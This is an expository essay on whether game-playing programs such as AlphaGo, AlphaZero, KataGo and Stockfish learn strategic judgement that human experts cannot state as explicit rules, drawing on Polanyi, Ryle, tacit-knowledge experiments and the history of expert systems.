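# Can machines learn strategic knowledge that humans cannot state as explicit rules?

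## The question and the background it needs

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Strong players judge positions largely by eye. They say a group of stones has good shape when, roughly, the stones work well together, so that the group surrounds territory efficiently, will hold up in a fight, or has room to make itself safe from capture. They can explain their judgments with examples and some useful habits, but whether a shape is good also depends on the stones nearby, so they cannot give a beginner a reliable rule for judging the next position. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the top rank (9 dan), discussed this kind of intuition while commenting on a match in 2016. According to *Michael Redmond on Intuition*, a transcript by the blogger maraoz, he had come to think of it as a kind of half-memory of everything he had studied or played over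 decades, "something that we know, but we don't really know why we know it".

Programmers ran into the same difficulty. To write a Go program in the traditional way, they had to specify what makes a position good, and Nielsen (2016) recalls in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that decades of attempts produced disappointing programs. Players describe groups of stones as "light" or "heavy" and speak of *aji*, the dormant possibilities in a position. These concepts are much harder to program than the rules of the game, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*.

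Programs that learn overcame this difficulty. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the gap between programs and human players has widened since. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo, perhaps the strongest Go program today, by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he began the deciding game with a lead worth 18.5 points and won it by 11.5. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying beforehand, "It is currently impossible to beat artificial intelligence in an even game."

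In *Go Lives*, Lantz asked the American Go teacher Nate Morse where KataGo's advantage lies, and Morse said it was in judgement. He thinks Shin works out sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo, but when they lead to two quite different outcomes, KataGo can tell which is better and Shin cannot. This is a teacher's opinion, not a measurement. If he is right, KataGo judges shapes better than the people who know most about good shape, even though those people cannot turn their knowledge into rules and no programmer wrote such rules into KataGo.

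### Rules, strategy and tactics

In this report, an explicit rule is an instruction short and clear enough for a person to learn from words and apply to new cases. For example, chess beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. They can then work out that giving up a knight and a bishop for a rook loses a pawn's worth of material. The rule is sometimes misleading, but a beginner can learn it in a minute and use it in a position that has never arisen before.

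Go players have nothing like this for shape. Even naming shapes, which is much easier than judging them, is somewhat hard to do by rules. For *Machine-Learning of Shape Names for the Game of Go* (Ikeda, Shishido and Viennot, 2015), six strong amateurs labelled 11,526 moves from 60 games, using a list of 71 names. On one game that all six labelled, they agreed on the name 82.2% of the time. An existing program with 554 hand-written rules matched the players' labels on 73.7% of the moves. A program that learned from the labels matched them on 82.0%, about as often as the players agreed with each other. The comparison is a little unfair to the hand-written rules, because their programmers wrote them for a smaller 9×9 board and left out some shapes. The learning program also reached only 75.3% until the researchers redesigned its input features by hand.

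In this question, "rules" means rules for playing well, as distinct from the rules of a game, which determine which moves are legal and who has won. Programmers usually give a program the rules of the game, but these reveal very little about how to play well. Someone who knows only how the chess pieces move plays very badly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started from random play with "no domain knowledge except the game rules" and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

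Strategic knowledge is judgement of which positions and plans are good when the consequences are too many to work out in full. Tactics covers cases where the consequences are few enough to work out. In chess, for example, a white pawn may stand between its own rook and the black queen. If the pawn can capture a knight diagonally, the capture also opens the rook's line to the queen. Black has to rescue the queen, so White wins a knight. Players call this a discovered attack, and White can check it move by move before playing it. If the pawn has nothing to capture, it simply blocks the rook. White then has to judge how much that matters, because the answer depends on the next thirty moves or so, and nobody can check all the ways they could go.

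Strategic knowledge can sometimes be put into words. Nielsen explains that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, reduced the value of a rook behind its own pawn, and reduced it by less if the pawn could get out of the way by capturing. Whether some strategic knowledge is impossible to state remains open. In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, Cohen distinguishes tactics, which a player finds by immediate look-ahead, from strategy, which is everything else the player picks up by looking at the position and trusting instinct, though he adds that no fine line separates them. The difference is still real on a large board with long games, because nobody can look ahead to the end.

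### Two games that nobody can search to the end

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones takes them off the board. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Because Black goes first, White receives extra points, usually including a half point to prevent draws. In chess, each side has sixteen pieces of six types, each type with its own way of moving, and a player wins by attacking the enemy king so that it has no escape. Chess games can end in a draw. Neither game involves luck or hidden information.

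A game tree shows everything that can happen from a given position. It has a branch for each legal move, then a branch for each reply, and so on until every line ends in a finished game. A player who had the whole tree would not need judgement. They could work backwards from the finished games, marking a position as won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Every position in chess and Go therefore has a correct verdict. Lantz makes this point about Go, and adds that the solution may be beyond any physically possible computation.

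The trouble is that the tree grows very fast. The average number of legal moves per turn, called the branching factor, is about 35 in chess and 250 in Go, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. Two moves by each side therefore make about 35⁴ (1.5 million) sequences in chess and 250⁴ (3.9 billion) in Go. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon roughly estimated the number of possible chess games at 10¹²⁰, or 1,000⁴⁰, by allowing about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves and forty pairs to a game. For Go, Scientific American gives 10³⁶⁰. Both numbers far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

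A player or a program therefore has to stop looking ahead at some point and evaluate the position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classic design for game programs as a search function, which looks ahead, and an evaluation function, which gives a position a numeric score without playing it out. Strategic knowledge belongs mostly in the evaluation function. For chess, programmers could write a serviceable one by starting from the values of the pieces and refining them. Go offered no such starting point, which helps explain why strong Go programs took so long to develop. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, attributes the game's difficulty to both its enormous search space and the problem of evaluating positions and moves.

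### What a network learns, and how to measure the result

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. For a board game, the input is the position, coded as numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, combines the results and passes them to the next layer, and the last layer produces an answer. The parameters start out random, so the answers are worthless at first. To train the network, a computer feeds in a position for which a better answer is available, measures how far off the network's output was, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the computer repeats it over millions of positions. No one ever tells the network why an answer was right, and Nielsen says that the network "gets good for reasons no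 one really understands".

The better answers can come from human play or from the results of games. AlphaGo started with human play: its network learned to predict the moves in some 150,000 games by good players, and then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero had only its own games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) presents AlphaZero's network as a single function,

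(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(**z**),

where **z** is the position, θ stands for all the parameters together, and **p** and *v* are the two outputs. Training adjusts θ so that **p** moves towards the move that AlphaZero actually played in that position, and *v* towards the way the game ended.

The output **p** is the policy, which gives a probability for each possible move in a position. If the policy gives 0.6 to one move, 0.3 to another and 0.1 to the rest combined, a search can focus mostly on two moves out of 250. The output *v* is the value, the expected result of the game from this position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In Go without draws, a value of 0.6 means an 80% chance of winning, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

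A value combines a great deal of strategic judgement into one number. DeepMind, writing about its own program AlphaGo, singles out "influence", the effect of stones on the area around them. Influence often decides games, though nobody can measure it exactly. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's value network can judge it with precision because the network considers all the stones on the board at once.

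Elo ratings are the usual measure of playing strength for comparing programs with one another or with people. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Because Elo ratings depend only on results, a program with excellent judgement and little search could have the same rating as one with crude judgement and a great deal of search.

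### The argument

The case for answering yes to the question in the title has four premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

1. Skilled people decide on patterns that they cannot state as rules. The objection is that they might manage it after all with more effort and a better vocabulary, so that the missing rules tell us about the work nobody has done rather than about a limit.

2. A learning system needs examples or results, not stated rules. Critics can reply that the designers bring in knowledge of the game by another route, namely the design of the network, which by the AlphaZero researchers' own account arguably suits Go better than it suits chess or shogi.

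3. What the system acquires is knowledge: reliable judgement, and more than calculation. Against this, much of the strength may come from search, and the judgement has had holes in it, such as the nested groups of stones that KataGo misjudged until its developers trained it on them.

4. People still cannot state as rules what the system has acquired. But researchers have begun to look for chess knowledge inside AlphaZero's network, and what they can find there they may eventually be able to put into words.

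Therefore machines can learn strategic knowledge that humans cannot state.

The conclusion depends on some premises more than others. If Go professionals could write down everything they know about shape, the conclusion would still hold in a narrower form, because a program that judges better than they do has presumably learned something beyond what they could write. If the programs' strength came entirely from calculation, they would still win, but they would have no strategic knowledge that people might be unable to state. If people could state what the network has learned, the conclusion would be false, however well the program played.

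Evidence that a machine's knowledge cannot be stated can also be a reason to doubt that it is knowledge. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017) complains that whatever AlphaGo has derived about Go is entirely implicit, since the machine cannot communicate it and people can get at it only by playing against the machine. This agrees with the fourth premise, but the post's title also raises a doubt about the third, that perhaps something people can get at only in this way should not count as knowledge. Anyone who accepts that standard has to apply it to Redmond's half-memories as well.

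## What it means that a rule cannot be stated

Two of the four premises are about what people cannot state. The first concerns the patterns that skilled players use, and the fourth concerns what a machine has acquired. "Cannot" might mean at least three things here:

1. Not yet stated. The expert has never put the rule into words, but somebody could, perhaps an outsider.
2. Too long. A correct rule exists, but it has so many conditions and exceptions that nobody could learn it from words and apply it.
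3. Beyond words. No statement of any length could give the skill to someone who lacks it.

*The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) mentions people who know their way around their own parish but cannot draw a map of it. Their knowledge has not yet been stated, but it could be, since a surveyor could draw the map. The tables of solved chess endgames give the correct result for every position they cover, but they amount to a rule too long for anyone to memorise. The usual example of a skill that cannot be put into words is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a book.

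The answer to the title question depends on the sense in which a rule cannot be stated. If people merely haven't stated it yet, the answer is a modest yes. A machine can start learning from examples before anyone has written the rule, but once someone writes it, the rule is no longer one that humans cannot state.

If humans cannot state a rule because it is too long, the answer to this report's question can remain yes, because human memory and patience will not increase enough to handle it. Evidence could still overturn that answer. For example, a short rule that judged Go positions nearly as well as KataGo's network would refute the claim for Go.

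The claim that the skill cannot be put into words at all is the most impressive of these but the least helpful. A trained program is a file of numbers. If someone copies the file to a second computer of the same kind, that computer plays as well as the first, so symbols can transfer the skill between machines. Someone who still says that no symbols could convey the skill might deny that the program has it, and then the answer to the title question is no. Or they might mean that the symbols could never convey it to a *person*, which is closer to the claim that the rule is too long for people to use.

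### Polanyi on knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowing* (1962), his earlier article in a physics journal, argues that a cyclist coordinates a complex pattern of muscular acts and must in some sense know how to perform each of them. Yet the cyclist cannot say what these acts are, and may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how balancing works.

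Polanyi's explanation is that people know some things by attending to them, and others by relying on them while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses. Similarly, people recognise a face by relying on details they could not list. Polanyi mentions that the British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him pictures of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when they showed him a film of the man walking about.

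Go players' talk about shape fits this description well. A player attends to whether a group will live or surround territory, and relies on the arrangement of the stones to judge this.

Polanyi allows, though, that people can sometimes state details that were unstated at first. He says researchers who film and measure a skilled movement can identify some of its parts. He also describes experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. Once someone identified the right syllables, the participants could easily notice them.

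He even gave the rule for balancing a bicycle. When the bicycle leans by an angle *α* at speed *v*, the rider must steer into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius *r* that follows

*r* ∝ *v*² / *α*.

A rider at half the speed therefore needs a curve with a quarter of the radius. The rule is short, but nobody rides by consulting it. Riders have no time to estimate the angle, and a beginner could not steer that accurately anyway. So a statement can describe a skill correctly without being enough to teach it.

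Polanyi makes the stronger claim that instructions always leave a gap which pupils have to bridge by their own intelligent effort, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. He concludes that all understanding is tacit. This is plausible, but it applies to everything taught in words. A beginner learning the values of the chess pieces also has a gap to bridge, but she does it in a minute, while a Go player takes years to learn to recognize good shape. The size of the gap is what matters for strategic knowledge, and Polanyi offers no way to measure it. A rule can count as explicit even if it leaves a gap, as long as an ordinary learner can bridge it.

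### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a more formal argument against what he calls the intellectualist view, that acting intelligently means considering true propositions and then putting them into practice. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all but may still play stupidly, because the right maxim does not occur to him at the right moment or because he cannot see how it applies. Further maxims about when to use the first ones would not help, because he could misapply those too.

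Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* begins with a version that has three premises:

1. Whoever performs an action uses knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing that some proposition is true.
3. Using one's knowledge of a proposition requires contemplating the proposition.

Suppose someone moves a bishop. By the first premise, she uses her knowledge of how to move it. By the second, this is knowledge of a proposition, and by the third, she must contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also an action, so she must first contemplate a further proposition about how to do that, and so on forever. Nobody could ever begin to act. Since people do act, one of the premises is false, and Ryle rejects the second.

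Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in their 2001 article "Knowing How" that the problem lies in the first and third premises. The first is plausible only for intentional actions, since it does not follow from Hannah's digesting her food that she knows how to digest it. The third fails because people can use knowledge without contemplating it. In an example they take from the philosopher Carl Ginet, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, using the knowledge that this opens it without putting the proposition into words, even silently. A defender of Ryle might answer that the contemplating happens automatically, much as digestion does. But then it is not an intentional action, so the first premise does not cover it and the regress stops after one step.

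Noë (2005) objects to this argument in *Against intellectualism*. He says that digestion is not something Hannah does, since her digestive system does it in her. He also says that people's failure to notice themselves contemplating propositions proves little, because they might do it unconsciously and still be doing something. Stanley and Williamson seem to have the stronger argument. Noë shows that the third premise might be true, but the regress works only if it is true every time anyone uses a piece of knowledge, and nobody has given a good reason to believe that.

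Other versions of the argument are harder to dismiss. One, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Brian Weatherson, is about intelligent performances rather than actions. Bringing the right maxim to mind can be intelligent even if the player did not choose to do it, so it seems to require know-how. This is much closer to the problem with Ryle's stupid chess player. Intellectualists reply that such a performance may be evidence that someone knows how to do something, even if that knowledge did not guide it. Noë argues that grasping a proposition requires having its concepts, and that at some point having a concept must consist in an ability, such as telling red things from others, because otherwise each concept would need further propositions to explain it.

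The intellectualist also has to explain why knowing facts about how to do something often doesn't enable a person to do it. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The statement is true and the pupil believes it, so the pupil now knows a proposition about how to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, gives a similar example from football, in which a player may know that he should kick the ball in a certain way and still not know how to score.

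Stanley and Williamson answer that the pupil knows the right proposition, but not in the way that knowing how to swim requires. He must know it under a "practical mode of presentation", which a demonstration cannot supply. Critics object that this phrase is obscure, or that it assumes the know-how it should explain. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify it by comparing it to computer programs. A program breaks a task into operations the system can already carry out and specifies how to combine them. On her account, someone represents a task practically when they represent it through instructions that break down into operations they can already perform.

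The dispute between Stanley and Ryle matters little for strategic knowledge, because on either view a person can be told how to do something and still be unable to do it. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, holds that a person who learns to swim learns a fact, but a pupil can hear that fact in full and still sink. If Ryle is right, the swimmer has an ability that is not knowledge of a fact, so hearing facts about swimming is not enough to acquire it.

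Neither side says that the skill is impossible to describe. Ryle writes that experts "cannot tell us what they know", but also that explaining why a skilled person tends to succeed is always "possible in principle, if not in practice". These claims are consistent because he distinguishes a skill from an explanation of it. Izaak Walton could write a manual of fishing because people already knew how to fish, and Ryle thought such manuals useful for beginners. But he rejected the idea that a skilled chess player who has never heard the maxims must be following them "implicitly". He argued that if a fool can know the maxims explicitly and still play badly, then knowing them implicitly does not explain why anyone plays well.

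### Dreyfus, Collins and Autor

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people become skilled in stages. Beginners follow rules they can apply without understanding the situation, such as the values of the chess pieces. With experience they start to see what matters in a position, and at the highest levels they see what to do without deliberating. Hubert concluded that, if this account is right, asking experts for rules to program into a machine is a mistake, because it makes them fall back on what they learned as beginners.

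The brothers reported an informal test in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at about five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Although the sums should have taken up most of his capacity to calculate, he did at least as well as his opponent, a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he was not working through a chain of reasoning. But the test involved only one player, and it does not show whether someone else could write down what he was doing instead.

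According to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, Dreyfus held that nobody can describe the proficient, expert and master levels of skill and write them into a machine. He also held that machine learning could not reach these levels, because the skill is too deeply embodied. The second claim is false for board games, since AlphaGo had no body and surpassed the best human players. AlphaGo does not refute the first claim, because nobody wrote its judgement into it as a description. Dreyfus's argument from embodiment may still be right about skills that depend on the body more than Go does, such as nursing or carpentry.

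The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, is knowledge that people could describe if they made the effort, but have not described because of their relationship to one another. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person doesn't know. A case from the 1980s seems to fit this description. Engineers at Matsushita could not get a bread-making machine to knead properly, so Ikuko Tanaka, from the software team, apprenticed herself to a hotel's head baker. She noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it, and after a year of trials the engineers had a prototype that did the same.

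Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the nature of human bodies and brains. Scientists may be able to write it down, as Polanyi did for riding a bicycle, but people cannot use the written version. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Examples are knowing what is appropriate to say in a conversation and how to ride a bicycle through the traffic of a particular city. Collins thinks we do not know how to make this kind explicit and cannot even imagine how it might be done.

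Of the kinds of tacit knowledge Collins describes, only the collective kind comes close to being impossible to put into words, and strategic knowledge of Go does not seem to belong to it. The community of players decides which shapes have names and which openings are in fashion, but who wins from a given position depends only on the rules of the game. If Collins's division is right, a professional's ability to judge shape is either relational, and so not yet stated, or somatic, in which case the rule may be too long or too quick for anyone to follow.

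MIT economist David Autor applied Polanyi's observation to jobs in his 2014 paper "Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth". To automate a task in the ordinary way, a programmer has to specify every step. Computers therefore took over work that follows clear procedures, such as bookkeeping and repetitive production, much of which had paid mid-range wages. They had far less effect on jobs that need judgement or persuasion, and on jobs such as cleaning and caring for people, where workers must constantly adapt to circumstances.

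For Autor's purposes, it hardly matters why the rules are missing. A programmer with no rules to write down is stuck whether nobody has found them, they are too long, or they could not exist. Autor also discussed learning from examples as a way around the problem, and this does not require the rules either. A machine can learn a skill from examples even if a psychologist could have stated the rule briefly, so we cannot infer from AlphaGo's success that language has a deep limit, or why programmers had no rules to write down. To find out why, we have to study people.

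### What experiments on people found

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, psychologists at Oxford, put volunteers in charge of a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the volunteer chose how many workers to employ and tried to bring output to a target, typically 9,000 tons. The computer calculated the output from the equation

*P*<sub>new</sub> = 2*W* − *P*<sub>old</sub> + *e*,

where *W* is the number of workers in hundreds, *P* is the output in thousands of tons, and *e* is a random error of −1, 0 or 1. The volunteers did not see the equation. Suppose the last output was 7,000 tons and the volunteer employs 800 workers. Leaving out the random error, the factory produces 16 − 7 = 9, or 9,000 tons, which is on target. If she sensibly keeps the same 800 workers, the next output is 16 − 9 = 7, and she is back at 7,000.

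Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared how well people controlled such systems with how well they answered a written questionnaire afterwards. Over three experiments, practice significantly improved people's control but had no effect on their answers. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk through what they were doing as they did it. The instructed volunteers closely resemble Ryle's stupid chess player, who could recite the maxims but not apply them.

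The experiment is weaker evidence for an unstatable skill than it first appears, because the task has a short, easily learned rule that the experimenters could have stated, even though the volunteers had not. The right workforce, in hundreds, is halfway between the last output and the target, both in thousands of tons. With a target of 9,000 tons, that is 800 workers after an output of 7,000 tons and 900 after an output of 9,000.

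In a 1994 review of such experiments, David Shanks and Mark St. John also argued that a test can show that people cannot report what they have learned only if it asks for the information they actually used and is sensitive enough to detect whatever they consciously know. Someone might control the factory by remembering particular turns, such as "800 workers did the job last time output was 7,000". She could put this knowledge into words, but a question about how workers affect output in general, or about a situation she never met, would not reveal it.

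In a later paper, *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offer a similar explanation for the strange finding that people who controlled the factory well sometimes answered questions about it *worse* than people who controlled it badly. They point out that a good controller keeps the factory near its target and so sees few other situations, while a bad one sees many and can answer more questions about them. Their two experiments supported this, although the effect appeared only under some conditions. A low score on the questionnaire is therefore not necessarily evidence of a separate kind of learning that people cannot put into words.

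Chick sexing was long a favourite example of a skill that nobody can explain. Commercial hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks on the first day, when they look almost the same. An expert squeezes open a chick's vent, glances at a tiny structure inside and decides the chick's sex, sorting around a thousand chicks an hour with very few errors. Training traditionally took years.

Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar studied chick sexing in 1987. They interviewed and watched a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks over fifty years, and collected 18 photographs, including rare and difficult cases. People with no experience got 60.5% of them right, a little better than guessing. In brief instructions, Biederman and Shiffrar then showed them where to look and told them to check whether the structure there bulged outwards, as in males, or was flat or hollow, as in females. On a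 second attempt they got 84% right, compared with 72% for experts who judged the same photographs.

A page of instructions is still not enough to make someone a chick sexer. The photographs showed the structure already exposed and in focus, but much of the real work is holding a struggling chick and finding the right spot quickly. Experts were also not used to judging photographs. But telling male from female by eye, which people had thought impossible to explain, turned out to depend largely on one contrast in one place. The rule had gone unstated because nobody who knew how to analyse shapes had looked for it.

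Good shape in Go probably has no single hidden cue like the one in chick sexing, though this is a guess from the nature of the task. A chick sexer can ignore everything except one small bump, while a stone on the far side of the board can change a Go player's judgment of a shape. Go teachers have also looked for rules for centuries, with a strong motive to find them, and have come up with proverbs that have many exceptions.

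Chess gives better evidence of what such knowledge might be. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, and asked each to rebuild the position from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the others.

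The master therefore relied on recognising familiar groups of pieces, not simply on a better memory. Chase and Simon saw this in the timing, since players put down several pieces in quick succession, then paused before the next few. The pieces within a burst usually attacked or defended each other or stood close together. Simon and a colleague used a computer simulation to estimate that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns, and 50,000 became the usual figure. The experiment included only one master. When researchers later pooled many studies, they found that masters have a small advantage even on random positions, but the large difference on real positions has held up well.

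Any single chess pattern can be described completely in words, such as "king on g1, rook on f1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2", but there are too many patterns to learn from descriptions. At a minute each, reading out 50,000 patterns with a note on what to do about each would take 833 hours, or more than a hundred working days, and the listener would still not recognise them at a glance. Masters do remember this many patterns, but they learn them by playing and studying games, much as people learn most of their vocabulary without reading the dictionary.

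Chase and Simon, however, measured memory, not judgement. They hypothesised that masters play well because recognising a pattern also brings a good move to mind. Even if this is true, a list of patterns does not settle what to do when one pattern favours attacking and another favours waiting.

### Is a trained network already a statement?

One objection, which would settle the whole question, is that people can state everything a trained network has learned by printing out all its parameters with exact instructions for using them. The printout would contain nothing vague and leave nothing to the reader's intuition.

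The objection is right that the printout completely describes how the program judges a position. No one has a complete description of how a human player does this. The printout also refutes the idea that the machine's judgement cannot be expressed in symbols of any kind.

A person calculating by hand, at one multiplication a second without sleeping, would need about 45 years to judge one chess position with AlphaZero's network. In the published design, the main body of the network has 38 layers with about 590,000 numbers in each, or some 22 million altogether. Each number is used in one multiplication for nearly every one of the 64 squares, which makes roughly 1.4 billion multiplications per position.

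A schoolchild could carry out every step in the printout, so it meets Pavese's condition that a person can execute the instructions down to the most basic step. A typical step would be to multiply the output of one unit by 0.031 and add the result to a running total. Because the instructions never refer to a weak king or a blocked rook, a person who followed them would evaluate one position without learning anything about chess or getting better at judging the next position.

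So the printout is a rule, but it is too long to be an explicit one. The objection depends on reading "cannot be stated" as "has no exact description", but the claim about length allows for one. Whether the instructions are too long does depend on the reader, since a computer gets through them in a fraction of a second, but the question in the title is about what humans can state.

However, a file this large can encode a rule that is short to state. A programmer could train a network with 22 million numbers only to add up the values of the chess pieces, and its printout would be just as unreadable, although the rule fits on one line. A network that had learned to run the sugar factory would also encode a rule that short. The printout sets only an upper limit on how long a statement of the knowledge has to be. To show that no short statement exists, someone has to try to write one and measure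 how much playing strength is lost.

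## Experts' written rules compared with learned judgement

People have tried to write down expert judgement since at least the 1960s, and some measured how well the written version worked. Many of the early attempts were expert systems, programs that give advice by applying if–then rules. To build one, a programmer usually interviewed a specialist.

### Interviewing the experts

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating serious bacterial infections. Specialists went through cases with programmers and explained what they would conclude and why, and the programmers turned each explanation into a rule. They ran the program on more cases, and when its advice seemed wrong, they looked for the missing or faulty rule. After a few years MYCIN had about 500 rules.

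Under one rule for bacteria in the blood, the program concluded with a certainty of 0.7 that the bacteria were *Bacteroides* if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and they had probably entered through the gut. The specialists chose these numbers, on a scale where 1 meant definitely true. When two rules with certainties *x* and *y* supported the same conclusion, the program combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. A doctor could ask to see which rules had led to the advice.

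In 1979, Victor Yu and his colleagues published a test of MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists from outside Stanford judged the proposed treatments without knowing which came from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists. Ten cases is a small sample, but the program seems to have been about as good as the people whose knowledge went into it. Medicine probably suited written rules, because doctors already had names for the organisms, tests and drugs, and were used to justifying their decisions to one another.

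In many other fields, getting rules out of people was very slow. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of expert systems, described this as a bottleneck in 1977, and it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, reports that builders were content with one working rule per person per day. The largest rule sets written this way had not gone far beyond 2,000 rules. At one rule a day and 250 working days a year, one person would need 200 years to enter the 50,000 patterns that a chess master is thought to know, although Shapiro warns that a pattern is not always equivalent to a rule.

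Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, argued in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) that getting rules from experts has a worse problem than slowness, which a patient enough team could overcome. He thought that the more complex a skill is, the larger the share of it that experts hold as intuition and cannot access. He calls his laboratory's tests of this "conclusive" but gives no figures there. Even if he was right, a rule that experts can't state isn't necessarily long, since a chick sexer could not state a rule that turned out to fit on a page.

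### Deep Blue and the early Go programs

Fast search could make up for a crude evaluation function, so chess programmers did not have to write down everything experts knew. Suppose the function does not account for a threat to a queen. If the program searches a few moves further, it reaches positions where the queen has been captured, and counting the pieces reveals the loss. The written rules are only needed to evaluate positions where most of the captures and threats have already played out.

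Deep Blue took experts' written rules about as far as they could go in 1997. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, and its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns. Its developers set most of the values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. No person could apply that much at the board, and the developers had still not written down how Kasparov judged positions. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion at an AI conference, had already noted that psychological studies showed people reasoning about chess quite differently from the programs. Deep Blue's victory is therefore poor evidence that chess experts can state what they know.

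In Go, programmers had trouble writing even a crude evaluation. An early attempt by Albert Zobrist in the late 1960s gave each point with a black stone +50 and each with a white stone −50. Every positive point then added 1 to each of its neighbours, every negative point subtracted 1, and the program repeated this four times. The numbers spread out from the stones and gave a rough map of each side's influence.

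The map treats all stones alike. If White can capture a group of black stones whenever she likes, that group gives Black no influence and will end up as White's points, but Zobrist's procedure still counts it in Black's favour. To correct this, a program has to work out whether the group can survive, which may depend on whether a neighbouring group can, and so on. Later programs had separate routines for life and death, connections between groups and territory, along with libraries of patterns. They took so long to evaluate each position that they could examine very few, so search could not make up for weak evaluation as it had in chess programs.

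Go programs that relied on written rules played poorly. In 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur player, gave Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs of the time, a head start of 29 stones and still won. Beginners normally get at most nine. Programs improved quickly from 2006, when programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which at first judged positions by playing out random games instead of applying a written evaluation.

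Nobody had found a usable evaluation function for Go after about forty years of trying. This suggests that no short one exists, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were few Go programmers, their computers were slow, and they could not have used a good rule that took a minute to apply.

### Stockfish changes its evaluation

Chess provides a much better comparison, because one program, Stockfish, has used a written and a learned evaluation with the same search. Stockfish is open source and has been among the strongest chess programs in the world for over a decade. It uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect its choice, and scores the positions where the search stops. Until 2020 it scored them with code its developers had written to express ideas such as king safety. They tested changes to this code by playing versions of the program against each other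 thousands of times.

On 6 August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could do the scoring in place of the hand-written code. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two matches between the two versions. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a score of 63% or a lead of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with twice as much time and more processing power, its lead was 89 points.

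Stockfish with the network won even though it searched more slowly. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that it examined about half as many positions per second. Both sides had the same time on the clock, so its better evaluation must have more than made up for the lost search.

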